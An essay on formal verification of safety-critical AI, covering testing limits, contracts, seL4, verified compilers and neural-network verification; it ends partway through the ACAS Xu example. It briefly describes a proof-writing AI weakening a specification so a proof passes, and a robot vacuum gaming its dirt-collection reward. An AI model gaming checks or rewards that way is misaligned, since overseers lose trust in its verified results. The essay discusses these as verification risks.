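# Whether transparency and modularity make safety-critical AI systems easier to verify

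## What verification is and why design might affect it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its written specification. Engineers use it on processor chips, rail controls, flight software and pacemakers, alongside testing, review and experience in service. Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems are harder to verify because they come from training rather than a designer's plan, and even the people who trained them cannot explain in detail how they work. A long-standing view in engineering is that safety-critical AI should therefore be transparent, so that people can see and understand how it produces its outputs, and modular, so that engineers can examine its parts mostly one at a time. On this view, such systems are easier to prove safe than opaque or randomised ones.

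### What a proof needs

A verification claim normally states that a system S, in an environment E, satisfies a property P. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a verifier as a procedure that takes S, E and P and answers yes or no. If the answer is no, it usually also returns a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates P. A yes covers every input and every behaviour of the environment that the models allow, including those no tester would have thought of.

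Verification can't start until each term is defined mathematically. S is the easy one for ordinary software and hardware, since the program text or circuit description already defines it exactly. The weights of a trained neural network define it just as exactly, but Seshia and colleagues are concerned about the large number of parameters, the non-linear steps between them, and the fact that some systems keep learning after the proof is finished.

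E describes everything outside the system that can affect the outcome. People who verify device drivers can use a loose description, one that permits more behaviour than the real world will produce, because a proof that covers every permitted behaviour also covers the real ones. This approach fails for a car in rush-hour traffic. Nobody can list all the variables that matter, and a description loose enough to be safe permits so many impossible situations that the verifier returns mostly false alarms.

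P is the specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. "Keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" can be written as a formula, but nobody knows how to write "tell humans from other objects" as a condition on pixels. Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car exactly, rather than that of the object recogniser. That seems sensible, but the car still depends on the recogniser, because it can keep its distance only from objects it has detected.

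### Testing, verification and assurance

Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. In black-box testing the tester ignores the system's internal structure, whereas a proof has to use it. A participant in an online discussion, *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, illustrated the difference with quicksort, a common sorting algorithm. Quicksort looks fast every time when tested on a thousand large random lists. But a few rare orderings make its running time grow with the square of the list's length, and an attacker who has studied the code can construct one. Another participant objected that any serious tester would try those orderings. They would, but only because people have analysed quicksort and know which orderings are slow.

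Assurance is broader than verification. It is justified confidence that a system is safe enough, based on proofs, tests, analysis and operating experience together. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) links that confidence to a defined scope of operation and calls for it throughout the system's life.

A correct proof can still give poor assurance that a system is safe. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, retells a case that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson described forty years ago. A computer controlling a chemical reactor was required to leave all controlled variables unchanged if a fault occurred. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the catalyst valve. The plant's engineers had used "controlled variables" to mean temperature and pressure, but the programmers took it to mean software values such as the valve setting, so the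 valve stayed open and the reactor overheated. A verifier given the programmers' reading of the requirement would have passed the program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make the general point that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, not to the product in the world.

### How far testing alone can go

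Given these weaknesses, one might prefer simply to test for a very long time. The arithmetic rules this out for the most critical systems. Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs a clean run so long that a system with rate p would manage it only one time in twenty:

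(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, did this calculation for self-driving cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that showing that the cars match a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles takes 275 million miles without a death. Civil aircraft have a far stricter target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, for which the same rule requires about 3 billion hours without one, or 340,000 years. A target this strict is reasonable because, by Littlewood and Strigini's account, a system that just meets it still has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft carries many critical systems.

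Even with many copies on test at once, verifying a very low failure rate can take too long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, the expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Debugging a program until it meets the target can also take too long. Extrapolating from a real program's failure data, they estimated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

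Redundancy looks more promising, but its benefit depends on whether the redundant versions fail independently. If three teams each write a version of a program that is wrong on one input in a million, and the versions fail independently, a majority vote will be wrong on about three inputs in a trillion. In the best-known test of this assumption, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. This matters for modular design too, because multiplying the failure rates of separate parts requires some reason to think that the parts fail independently.

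The limit has exceptions, because it is most severe for systems that take many inputs per second. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, a system that takes one input a day needs a little over a year of testing if engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second. Computers have also become much faster since then. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that simulation had made very large test campaigns feasible. They thought the doubt was now whether the simulated tests were sound and whether the program that marked the answers could be trusted.

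Their 1993 paper also shows that an observer with no prior opinion about a system, who has watched it run for t hours without failure, should give even odds that it will run for another t hours. Someone who wants a median life of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must in effect start the test already believing the million-hour figure. That belief needs grounds other than a count of failures, and the obvious candidate is knowledge of how the system is built.

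### The belief in its own terms

In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler (1991) of NASA turned this into a rule for designers. They held that formal methods are powerful largely because they force a designer to keep the design "simple and modular enough to be rigorously analyzable". One of their worked examples has five processors and a permitted failure probability of one in a billion. Engineers who rely on testing must show that the system survives more than 99.9998% of single faults. That requires deliberately injecting over a million faults, which would take nearly two years of non-stop work at one a minute. Engineers can avoid this experiment if they design the system so that no single fault can bring it down, and prove it. Johnson and Butler would reject even a design with exceptional performance if validating it meant measuring hundreds of parameters.

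Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarised the corresponding view of AI in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013). Black-box testing gives some confidence in a system, but people can check it in more ways if they can inspect how it works. Many of the most useful AI methods, however, are among the least transparent. Systems that reason from written logical statements are typically more transparent than statistical ones, but fewer people use them. Muehlhauser suggested that, if this is right, there is a case for investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in tools that make opaque methods more transparent.

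He called this a common view, not a consensus, and raised three open questions about it. The first was whether systems stay transparent as they grow. A logical system with 200 rules may be easier to understand than a Bayesian network (a graph of variables linked by conditional probabilities) with 200 nodes, but it is much less clear which is easier to understand when one has 100,000 rules and the other 100,000 nodes. He also doubted that a method's category reliably predicts its transparency, since engineers can write the same probabilistic model as a logical system or a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network with several hundred nodes that match no human concept may be no easier to understand than a large neural network. Finally, he asked how much of a system's transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the tools used to inspect it.

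On the question of size, one participant in the online discussion of the post suspected that transparency had become a goal in itself rather than a means to safety, since no amount of it helps once a system is complex enough. This participant thought it better to build in layers and verify each one. Another replied that this already is transparent verification, because nobody can prove that the parts work, individually and together, without seeing them. I think both have a point, but they are using "transparency" to mean different things.

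Some specialists still hold this belief. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, hold that engineers can assure traditional software because they know exactly how it works, but must treat learned components as untrusted black boxes. They want engineers to surround the learned component with checks rather than make it transparent, so their approach relies more on modularity than on transparency.

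### Transparent, modular, random

"Transparent" can mean that the code or weights are available, that a person can follow the computation, or that a proof tool can analyse it efficiently. A system can easily have one of these properties without the others. Anyone can download the weights of an open language model, but nobody can tell from reading them why it gave a certain answer. Muehlhauser gave the example of a computer emulation of a human brain, which would still be mostly a black box to its owners even with every bit stored and searchable. Stripping the comments and meaningful names from a program makes it hard for a person to follow but doesn't change what a proof tool has to analyse. In the strict sense, transparency is the degree to which people can see and understand how a system produces its outputs. Whether that also makes proofs easier is an empirical question.

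Modularity means building a system from parts with defined interfaces, so that engineers can analyse each part mostly on its own. A part drawn as a separate box on a diagram cannot always be analysed this way. Shaw recalls a 1995 report by David Garlan and colleagues, who tried to assemble a system from components designed for reuse. Several components each took charge of the main event loop, the part of a program that decides what runs next, and their message formats did not match. The components' developers had documented them in good faith, but did not know which facts would matter to other components.

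Randomness can enter in three places, and complaints about "randomised" AI often fail to say which.

- In design: evolutionary algorithms mutate and recombine candidate solutions partly at random, and the training of a neural network usually starts from random values. The finished product may still be a fixed function that gives the same output for the same input every time.
- In operation: the system draws random numbers while it runs, so one input can lead to different outputs, and some properties then make sense only as statements about probability.
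- In the verification method: engineers pick tests at random, or use a randomised search for failures, on a system that may itself be entirely deterministic.

Randomness changes what must be proved about a system only if it occurs while the system is operating. A random design process may well produce a system that is hard to understand, but then the system's opacity is the obstacle to verification.

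### How design could help

The most direct way design can make verification easier is by making the proof smaller. Ten parts with 100 possible states each have 10^20 combined states, but only 1,000 states need checking if an engineer can deal with the parts separately. This works only if each part's assumptions about its neighbours hold, which assume-guarantee proofs have to establish.

Design can also determine whether anyone can state a property at all. Suppose a car has a perception module that lists objects and their positions, and a planner that chooses a path. "Never choose a path that passes too close to a listed object" is a precise statement about the planner. If one network instead turns camera images directly into steering commands, there is no list, and the same requirement has to be stated in terms of pixels. Even with separate modules, a proof about the planner doesn't guarantee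 that the car will avoid objects that the perception module misses or misplaces. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, point out that in autonomous vehicles learned perception builds the model of the world on which everything else depends, and they maintain that nobody can assure its accuracy.

Reviewers can also find faults by reading the system. A doctor who reads a rule in a medical system may notice that it is wrong, even in a case that no test covered. This method depends most on transparency to human readers. However, one participant in the 2013 discussion argued that readable code misleads reviewers, because they believe what a function's name suggests about what it does, and a test goes unwritten. Suggestive names can mislead a panel of experts but not a proof tool, so how much reviewers gain from a readable system should be measured.

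Lastly, a modular design may keep a fault inside the part where it began. A simple monitor can block a bad command from a complicated controller, so engineers can focus their verification on the monitor. But building parts separately does not guarantee that faults stay contained. Johnson and Butler cite an experimental F-16 fighter whose designers ran three computer channels without a common clock, because they feared that lightning or interference could otherwise disable all three at once. Most of the anomalies in flight tests came from oversights in joining systems that different teams had developed separately. Many came from unforeseen interactions between the unsynchronised channels and the logic that managed the redundancy, so the separation gave engineers more interactions to verify.

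## Proving a system correct part by part

To prove a system safe one part at a time, engineers need a way to combine the separate proofs. The standard method is assume-guarantee reasoning. Engineers write a contract for each part that states what the part assumes about its inputs and surroundings, and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. They prove that each part meets its contract and then check that the contracts fit together.

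### How the rule works

Take a simplified car that must stop for stationary obstacles. It has a distance sensor, a planner that sets the speed, and brakes that respond at once. Its engineers might write these contracts:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The air is clear | The reported distance is within 1 metre of the true distance |
| Planner | The reported distance is within 2 metres of the true distance, and the brakes slow the car by at least 5 m/s² | The speed v always satisfies v²/10 + 2 ≤ reported distance |
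| Brakes | The road is dry | The car slows by at least 6 m/s² |

A car travelling at v metres per second and braking at 5 m/s² needs v²/10 metres to stop. The planner adds a 2-metre margin for errors in the reported distance.

The engineers first prove each row on its own. Whoever works on the planner can rely on its assumption alone and ignore how the sensor and brakes work. Next, the engineers check that the other parts' guarantees imply that assumption. An error of at most 1 metre is also an error of at most 2 metres, and brakes that can slow the car at 6 m/s² can also slow it at 5. So the car can always stop in time if the air is clear and the road is dry. No part guarantees either condition, so the proof for the whole car has to assume both.

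As in the earlier example of ten parts, contracts make the proof much smaller. If each of the three parts can be in 1,000 states, a tool that explores the car as a single system may have to visit a billion states. With contracts, the tool explores each part separately, for a total of 3,000 states, and the engineers also make the two comparisons above. Contracts also help when the design changes. If a supplier replaces the brakes, engineers only have to prove that the new brakes meet the old contract.

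In practice the saving is usually smaller, because the tool must check each part against every input that its assumption permits. Someone also has to find contracts that work. If a planner must tolerate sensor errors of 50 metres, it can only move the vehicle very slowly, and if it needs distances correct to a millimetre, there may be no sensor accurate enough.

In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) argued that it should be possible to verify the design of an AI system, particularly one built from components whose guarantees combine into properties of the whole. They added that researchers still lacked a formal way to define and compare such designs.

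A small recent example shows the method's appeal and how easy it is to miss an assumption. *Trust by design* (Fettke and Reisig, 2026) models a company's refund department as six modules, including one for choosing who decides a claim and one for informing the customer. It derives one property from each module and chains the six together to conclude that the department eventually accepts or rejects every claim. But the property for choosing a decider applies only if an authorised member of staff is free, and the model forbids people to decide their own claims. If the only person authorised to handle an article claims a refund on it, nobody can decide the claim. The conclusion therefore needs an assumption about staffing that the final formula omits.

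### When the rule fails

Combining contracts is harder when the parts depend on each other in a circle. Suppose the brakes can reach 6 m/s² only if the planner has kept them from overheating, and the planner can keep them cool only if the brakes have met their own guarantee. The reasoning is still sound if both guarantees hold at the start and each one at step n + 1 depends only on the other at steps up to n. By induction, both then hold at every step.

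Without that separation, the argument can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose two programs each guarantee to send a message eventually, assuming that the other eventually sends one. If neither ever sends a message, both still satisfy their contracts, because neither assumption came true. An engineer who simply matched guarantees to assumptions would wrongly conclude that both messages arrive.

Shared resources cause other failures. Two programs may each meet their deadlines when they run alone and miss them when they share a processor. A faulty camera driver may overwrite the memory in which the planner stores its speed. The proof of the planner applies only to inputs that arrive through the planner's interface, so it doesn't cover this case.

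More generally, the rule works only if the contracts cover every way the parts affect each other. Nobody can be sure of having listed all of these for a physical machine, where parts also exchange heat, vibration and electrical noise. Software engineers, however, can run the parts on an operating system that blocks every interaction except those they have allowed, and they can try to prove that the blocking works.

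### The seL4 kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every program on the computer. seL4 is a very small kernel that an Australian team designed with verification in mind. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* the first complete proof of correctness for a general-purpose kernel. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code. The team wrote the 200,000-line proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step. The proof took about 20 person-years, including 9 on tools and methods that other projects could reuse, while designing and writing the kernel took 2.2.

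The team proved that the kernel's C code can do only what its abstract specification permits. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, never enters an infinite loop, and never lets a malformed request from another program subvert it. In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler (which translates C into machine code), the assembly code, the start-up code, the cache management and the hardware were all correct. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, reports that the proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C.

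Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof revealed another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places that someone had forgotten to update, but many were serious enough to crash the kernel or create a security hole.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) described later extensions of the result in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. One proof connected the C code to the machine code, so the team no longer had to assume that the compiler was correct. Another showed that a program cannot modify data without permission. The second proof took only 7.4 person-months because the team could prove the property for the short abstract specification, then use the existing proof to extend it to the code. They estimated that working directly on the code would have taken about ten times as long. By then the proofs and specifications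 had grown to 480,000 lines.

seL4 allows engineers to build modular systems on top of it, but its own proof was hardly modular. Kernels keep data that many functions share, and the team had to prove more than 150 invariants, which are statements that must stay true whatever the kernel does. Suppose the kernel keeps waiting programs in a linked list. Proving that the list functions maintain it correctly is not enough, because a pointer operation anywhere else in the kernel could damage it. In the first and largest stage of the proof, invariants took 80% of the effort.

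Later changes to the kernel show the same thing. The effort of updating the proof depended on how many other parts relied on the changed code, and the amount of code changed was a poor guide to it. When the team added a system call that combined existing ones, they built it in a day and adjusted the proof in under a week. They then added a new kind of temporary permission, which broke assumptions throughout the kernel. This changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify again, or 17% of the original proof effort.

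The team also simplified the design to keep the proof manageable, moving device drivers out of the kernel and mostly preventing interrupts (signals that make the processor pause its current task to handle an event) while the kernel was running. By 2014, the verified kernel passed messages between programs almost as fast as the best comparable kernels. But its worst-case delay in responding to an interrupt was about ten times as long as the team thought they could achieve if they didn't have to prove the kernel correct. That delay could matter in a fast control system.

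### Separation on a helicopter

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested whether a verified kernel could protect a much larger system that nobody had verified as a whole. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) included Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. One computer flew the aircraft, and another, the mission computer, communicated with the ground station and handled navigation by camera. In 2013 a professional attack team broke into the original version and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

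*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by members of the seL4 team, explains the redesign. The mission computer's software had been one large application running on Linux. Boeing's engineers first moved all of it into a virtual machine on top of seL4, a step that added no security by itself. They then divided it into partitions and allowed only limited communication between them. Finally, they rewrote the most critical functions, including communication and encryption, as small components in a language that prevents many common programming errors. They expected the camera and Wi-Fi software to have security holes and left it on ordinary Linux, in its own virtual machine.

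One aim was that only authenticated commands should reach the flight computer. To argue that the system met this aim, the engineers needed only the kernel's proof of isolation, correctly configured channels, and correct behaviour from the small component that checked the commands. They no longer had to show that the camera software was correct.

In February 2017 the attack team tried again during a flight that, according to DARPA, had two test pilots on board. The team had all the code and documentation, and the engineers had given them full control of the camera's virtual machine. They compromised some subsystems but couldn't affect the safe operation of the aircraft. The worst they could do from the camera's partition was send false data to the mission software, which checked what it received.

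This is strong evidence for separation, since the attackers started with more access than a real intruder would probably have. But the article acknowledges that the method works only for properties that the boundaries can enforce. A boundary can stop the camera software from sending commands to the flight computer, but it can't make the camera's data accurate.

*The Fracture Project* (2017), the account by Draper Laboratory's attack team, credits the programme with systems of "an unprecedented level of security", but lists weaknesses that remained at the end. The attackers got one of the programme's aircraft to leave its permitted area. They also made a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its designers had used a poor model of how quickly it could slow down. This is equivalent to a wrong figure in the brakes' row in the car example above. Other weaknesses lay in communications security,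 much of which the programme had ruled out of scope, and in the use of the verification tools. Non-experts sometimes thought the tools guaranteed more than they did.

### What outside testers found

Much of the evidence so far comes from people who built the systems. But two outside groups have searched verified software for bugs and recorded where each bug was, which makes it possible to compare the verified parts with the rest.

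Yang, Chen and colleagues tested 11 compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, each with only one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version disagreed with the majority, that compiler was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

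One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved most of the translation correct. Yang and colleagues found six bugs that made it produce wrong code, all in the unverified front end, the part that first reads the program. Two more bugs came from a gap in the description of the target processor. The developers had not specified how large a number could fit in a certain instruction, because they assumed that the next tool in the chain would catch any that were too large, which it did.

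The clearest result was in the middle section of the compiler, which rearranges a program to make it run faster. Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle section, but they found bugs in that section of all the other compilers, including 49 in GCC and 75 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. By early 2011 they had used about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and its latest development version was the only compiler in which they could not find a wrong translation.

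Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked at IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Developers had proved that each followed its protocol, the set of rules by which the computers coordinate. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months reading the code and testing it, and found 16 bugs:

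| Where the bugs lay | Number |
|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

The bugs in the shim layer are almost textbook cases of one part's guarantee not implying the next part's assumption. Verdi's server assumed that one network read would return a client's whole request. The operating system doesn't guarantee this, and a request that arrived in pieces could crash the server. Chapar used an algorithm that assumes a reliable network, but sent its updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicated update could overwrite newer data with older. Two of the three bugs in the verification tools were more worrying in principle, because they could lead the tools to accept incorrect programs.

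Fonseca and colleagues warn against generalising too far from three prototypes and 16 bugs. They also focused on the systems' own code and specifications, so they may have missed problems in the operating system or the core of the verifier. But they looked specifically for protocol errors and found none, while their survey of mature unverified systems found many. In both these prototypes and CompCert, proof removed the errors it covered, as far as anyone could find, and most of the remaining errors were at the boundary between verified code and something outside it.

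They also suggest that testers of verified systems could save effort by concentrating on the interface components, which typically had only a few hundred lines of code. Fonseca and colleagues built tools for this that automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

All three systems had proofs about the code that runs. Many engineers verify only a model of the design, which leaves another gap, between the model and the code. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) examined ZooKeeper, a widely used coordination service. One indivisible action in its protocol corresponds to several operations in the code, which run at the same time for speed. A proof about the protocol alone cannot reveal bugs that occur when those operations overlap. The researchers also inspected specifications from five other projects, including MongoDB and etcd, and concluded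 that such gaps are common.

### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson has a more basic objection to this approach. She argues that safety is a property of the whole system, and that many accidents arise from interactions between parts that each meet their specifications. Proving each part correct separately would not prevent such an accident.

One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. Sensors in its legs were meant to detect contact with the ground so that the software could shut down the engines. The jolt of the legs unfolding, high above the surface, could also produce a brief signal. The investigators concluded that the software had most probably stored this signal, treated it as a landing once it began checking for one at about 40 metres, and shut down the engines, letting the lander fall the rest of the way. The legs had behaved normally,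 and the software had followed the requirements its programmers received, which didn't mention the false signal.

Engineers who favour contracts can reply that their method exposes this kind of mismatch. The software assumed that a signal always meant a landing, but the legs could guarantee only that a landing would produce a signal. That guarantee doesn't imply the assumption, so the check between the contracts would have failed. On this view, the lander's engineers verified too little of the interaction between the parts, and the remedy is to specify the interfaces as carefully as the parts.

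That reply works for this accident, because engineers already knew from tests that the legs could produce false signals. But they would still have had to put that knowledge in the contract, and people often leave such things out. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 research papers on systems that combine software with physical machinery. It found that researchers rarely stated assumptions precisely. Assumptions about sensing, perception and neural networks matter most for a self-driving car or a medical robot, but those about sensing and perception were often too vague, and those about neural networks were seldom spelled out.

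Contracts also give no protection if the goal for the whole system is wrong. Russell and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner whose specification rewards it for the amount of dirt it collects. It can satisfy that specification by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt, and every component could meet its contract while it did so. Leveson's objection therefore applies to anyone who verifies only the parts. It is weaker against engineers who also verify the connections, though they still depend on people to notice which connections exist.

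### Proofs written by AI

Cost has been the main practical obstacle to proving systems correct this way. Klein and colleagues put the cost of seL4 at $362 per line of code, and expected a similar kernel to cost about $127 per line now that the tools exist. That compares well with other highly certified software, but few companies would pay it for an ordinary product.

Language models can now write many proofs, and engineers do not have to trust the model because a proof checker examines every step. Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues assembled more than 12,000 formal specifications for *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025) and asked models to write programs and prove that they met the specifications. Models available at the time succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language in which automatic solvers fill in much of the proof, 44% in a system for the Rust language, and 27% in Lean, which requires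 more explicit proofs. On an older Dafny test where the program is supplied and models write only the proof, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Models have improved considerably since then, so these figures are best read as a minimum.

These results do not translate directly into person-years saved, because most of the tasks involve short programs, whereas much of the work on seL4 went into proving properties that had to hold across the whole kernel. The effort spent on seL4 does give an idea of the possible savings. Of about 20 person-years, 11 went into the proofs specific to the kernel, and only about seven person-months into its formal specifications. If AI could write all the proofs, most of the work of verifying a new kernel would disappear.

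The remaining work would be harder to hand over to a model, because whenever a proof fails, someone has to decide whether the program or the specification is wrong. The first stage of the seL4 proof led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the more detailed design, and about half of these corrected real errors. A model that is free to change both the program and the specification can make the proof succeed by weakening the specification, and the proof checker will accept the result.

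Proofs that took less work would not have removed any of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found if they covered only the same components, because none of those bugs was in the verified protocols. The larger benefit may come from verifying more of the system. After Yang and colleagues reported bugs in CompCert's front end, its main developer extended the proof to cover part of that front end. If proofs become easy enough to produce, engineers could do the same for the layers that connect verified code to networks and disks, where most of the bugs in the distributed systems were.

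## How a neural network is formally verified

The proofs described so far are about programs that people wrote. seL4's developers could prove its invariants because they knew why each one should hold. Nobody has this knowledge of a trained neural network, and the numbers passed between its layers usually have no meaning that an engineer could put in a contract. A verifier therefore has to work from the weights alone, which is possible for small networks and some large ones.

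### The problem

A network N turns a list of numbers x into another list, N(x). The verifier also needs a set X of allowed inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. It must decide whether

for every x in X, N(x) is in Y.

A counterexample is an input in X whose output lies outside Y.

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a network as a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants, and applies a fixed function to the result. In the networks researchers verify most often, this function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

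Bollig compares two tiny networks, each with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output. The first has only 0, 1 and −1 as weights, and a patient reader can work out that it returns the larger of its inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and its function is much less clear. It seems to return the larger input with an error that varies, giving 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9), 92.79 for (4, 93) and 10.853 for (10, 0). If an engineer tried to prove that the error never exceeds 0.5 when both inputs are between 0 and 10, a verifier would find a counterexample such as (10, 0). If the engineer allowed an error of 0.9, it would find a proof. At this size, a verifier can handle either network in an instant, even though only the first is readable.

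### Bounding the output

Consider an even smaller network:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

This is the absolute value of x, so y is never more than 1. A verifier doesn't detect absolute values, so it has to calculate the limit.

The crudest method tracks the range of each number separately. If x lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is true but too loose, because both terms could equal 1 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time. The separate ranges don't record that both terms depend on the same x.

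Straight lines can keep that record. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1). This gives

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (−x + 1)/2.

When the verifier adds these, x cancels and y ≤ 1, which is exactly right.

The same trick works for any ReLU neuron. If its input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

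for any α from 0 to 1. Replacing the bent function with a pair of straight lines is called linear relaxation. If l and u have the same sign, the neuron is stable, and the verifier needs no approximation because ReLU is already a straight line over the whole range. Bound propagation applies these rules one layer at a time. The ranges for the first layer determine the lines for the second, and so on until the verifier has bounds on the output.

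Some tools store the same information as a zonotope, a shape that describes each number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. In the example, x is the unknown e₁. ReLU(x) becomes 1/4 + e₁/2 + e₂/4 and ReLU(−x) becomes 1/4 − e₁/2 + e₃/4, where the new unknowns e₂ and e₃ cover the approximation errors. e₁ cancels in the sum, leaving 1/2 + e₂/4 + e₃/4, which lies between 0 and 1. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) recommends zonotopes as a good compromise between speed and precision.

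All of these methods can overestimate the range of the output but never underestimate it, so a proof based on them is sound. Because they overestimate, they sometimes fail to prove things that are true. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that severe overestimates can lead to "stupid mistakes", but that the approach works well in practice.

### Splitting into cases

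A slightly different network shows what happens when the lines are not good enough:

y = ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(2x), with x between −1 and 1.

The two terms are always equal, so y is always 0. Linear relaxation replaces the first term with (x + 1)/2 and the second with αx, which gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx. The resulting upper bound on y is 1 when α = 0 and ½ when α = ½, which is the smallest bound any α gives. Searching for the best slopes is worthwhile, and the leading tools do it, but here it cannot prove that y is always 0.

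Splitting the problem at x = 0 fixes this. If x is positive or zero, both ReLUs are on and y = x − x = 0. If x is negative, both are off and y is again 0. The network is linear in each case, so the bounds are exact. Splitting would also have fixed the interval method's bounds in the first example, since one of the two terms is zero on each side of the split.

Branch and bound combines these steps:

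1. Search for a counterexample with the methods that attackers use to fool networks. If one turns up, stop.
2. Compute bounds on the output. If they prove the property, stop.
3. Otherwise, choose a neuron that could be on or off and treat the two possibilities as separate cases, or cut the set of inputs in half.
4. Repeat on each case until every one is settled or the time runs out.

Each split on a neuron removes one approximation. Once every neuron in a ReLU network is fixed on or off, standard methods for linear problems can settle the case exactly. With unlimited time and exact arithmetic, branch and bound would therefore always reach an answer.

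### The worst case and the usual case

Verification can take a very long time because k undecided neurons can produce up to 2^k cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means it belongs to a large family of problems with no known method that is always fast.

Verification can be slow because ReLU neurons can encode logic puzzles. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe test networks built this way in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. A condition such as "a or b or not c" can become ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which equals 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. To rule out values like 0.4, the network can also compute x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input, which is zero only when x is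 exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether all these quantities can be zero together could quickly solve any puzzle of this kind, which computer scientists don't expect to be possible.

Four of the 13 tools in the competition solved all 100 of these test problems anyway, but the puzzles had at most 100 variables. The theorem is about how the effort grows with the size of the problem, and many cases can still be easy.

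Most practical problems are easier than puzzles. A property often holds by a wide margin, so fairly loose bounds are enough to prove it, and a small set of inputs leaves many neurons stable. SuperSimple, one of the competition's tools, was deliberately built without splitting and still proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for the best tool. Its share would probably have been higher if several test sets had not excluded problems that simple bounds could settle.

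In another experiment that Ladner and colleagues report, Konstantin Kaulen ran the leading verifier on 60,000 properties of six image networks trained with methods that aim for provable robustness. The verifier settled 95% of the properties within the limit of 1,000 seconds each. The unsettled share ranged from 1.3% for one network to 14.3% for another of broadly similar design.

According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, a network can in theory approximate any suitable function so that even interval bounds suffice for verification, but constructing that network is likely to take exponential effort.

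### Collision avoidance for aircraft

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid colliding with another. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Its five inputs describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft, and its five outputs are scores, one for each possible piece of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

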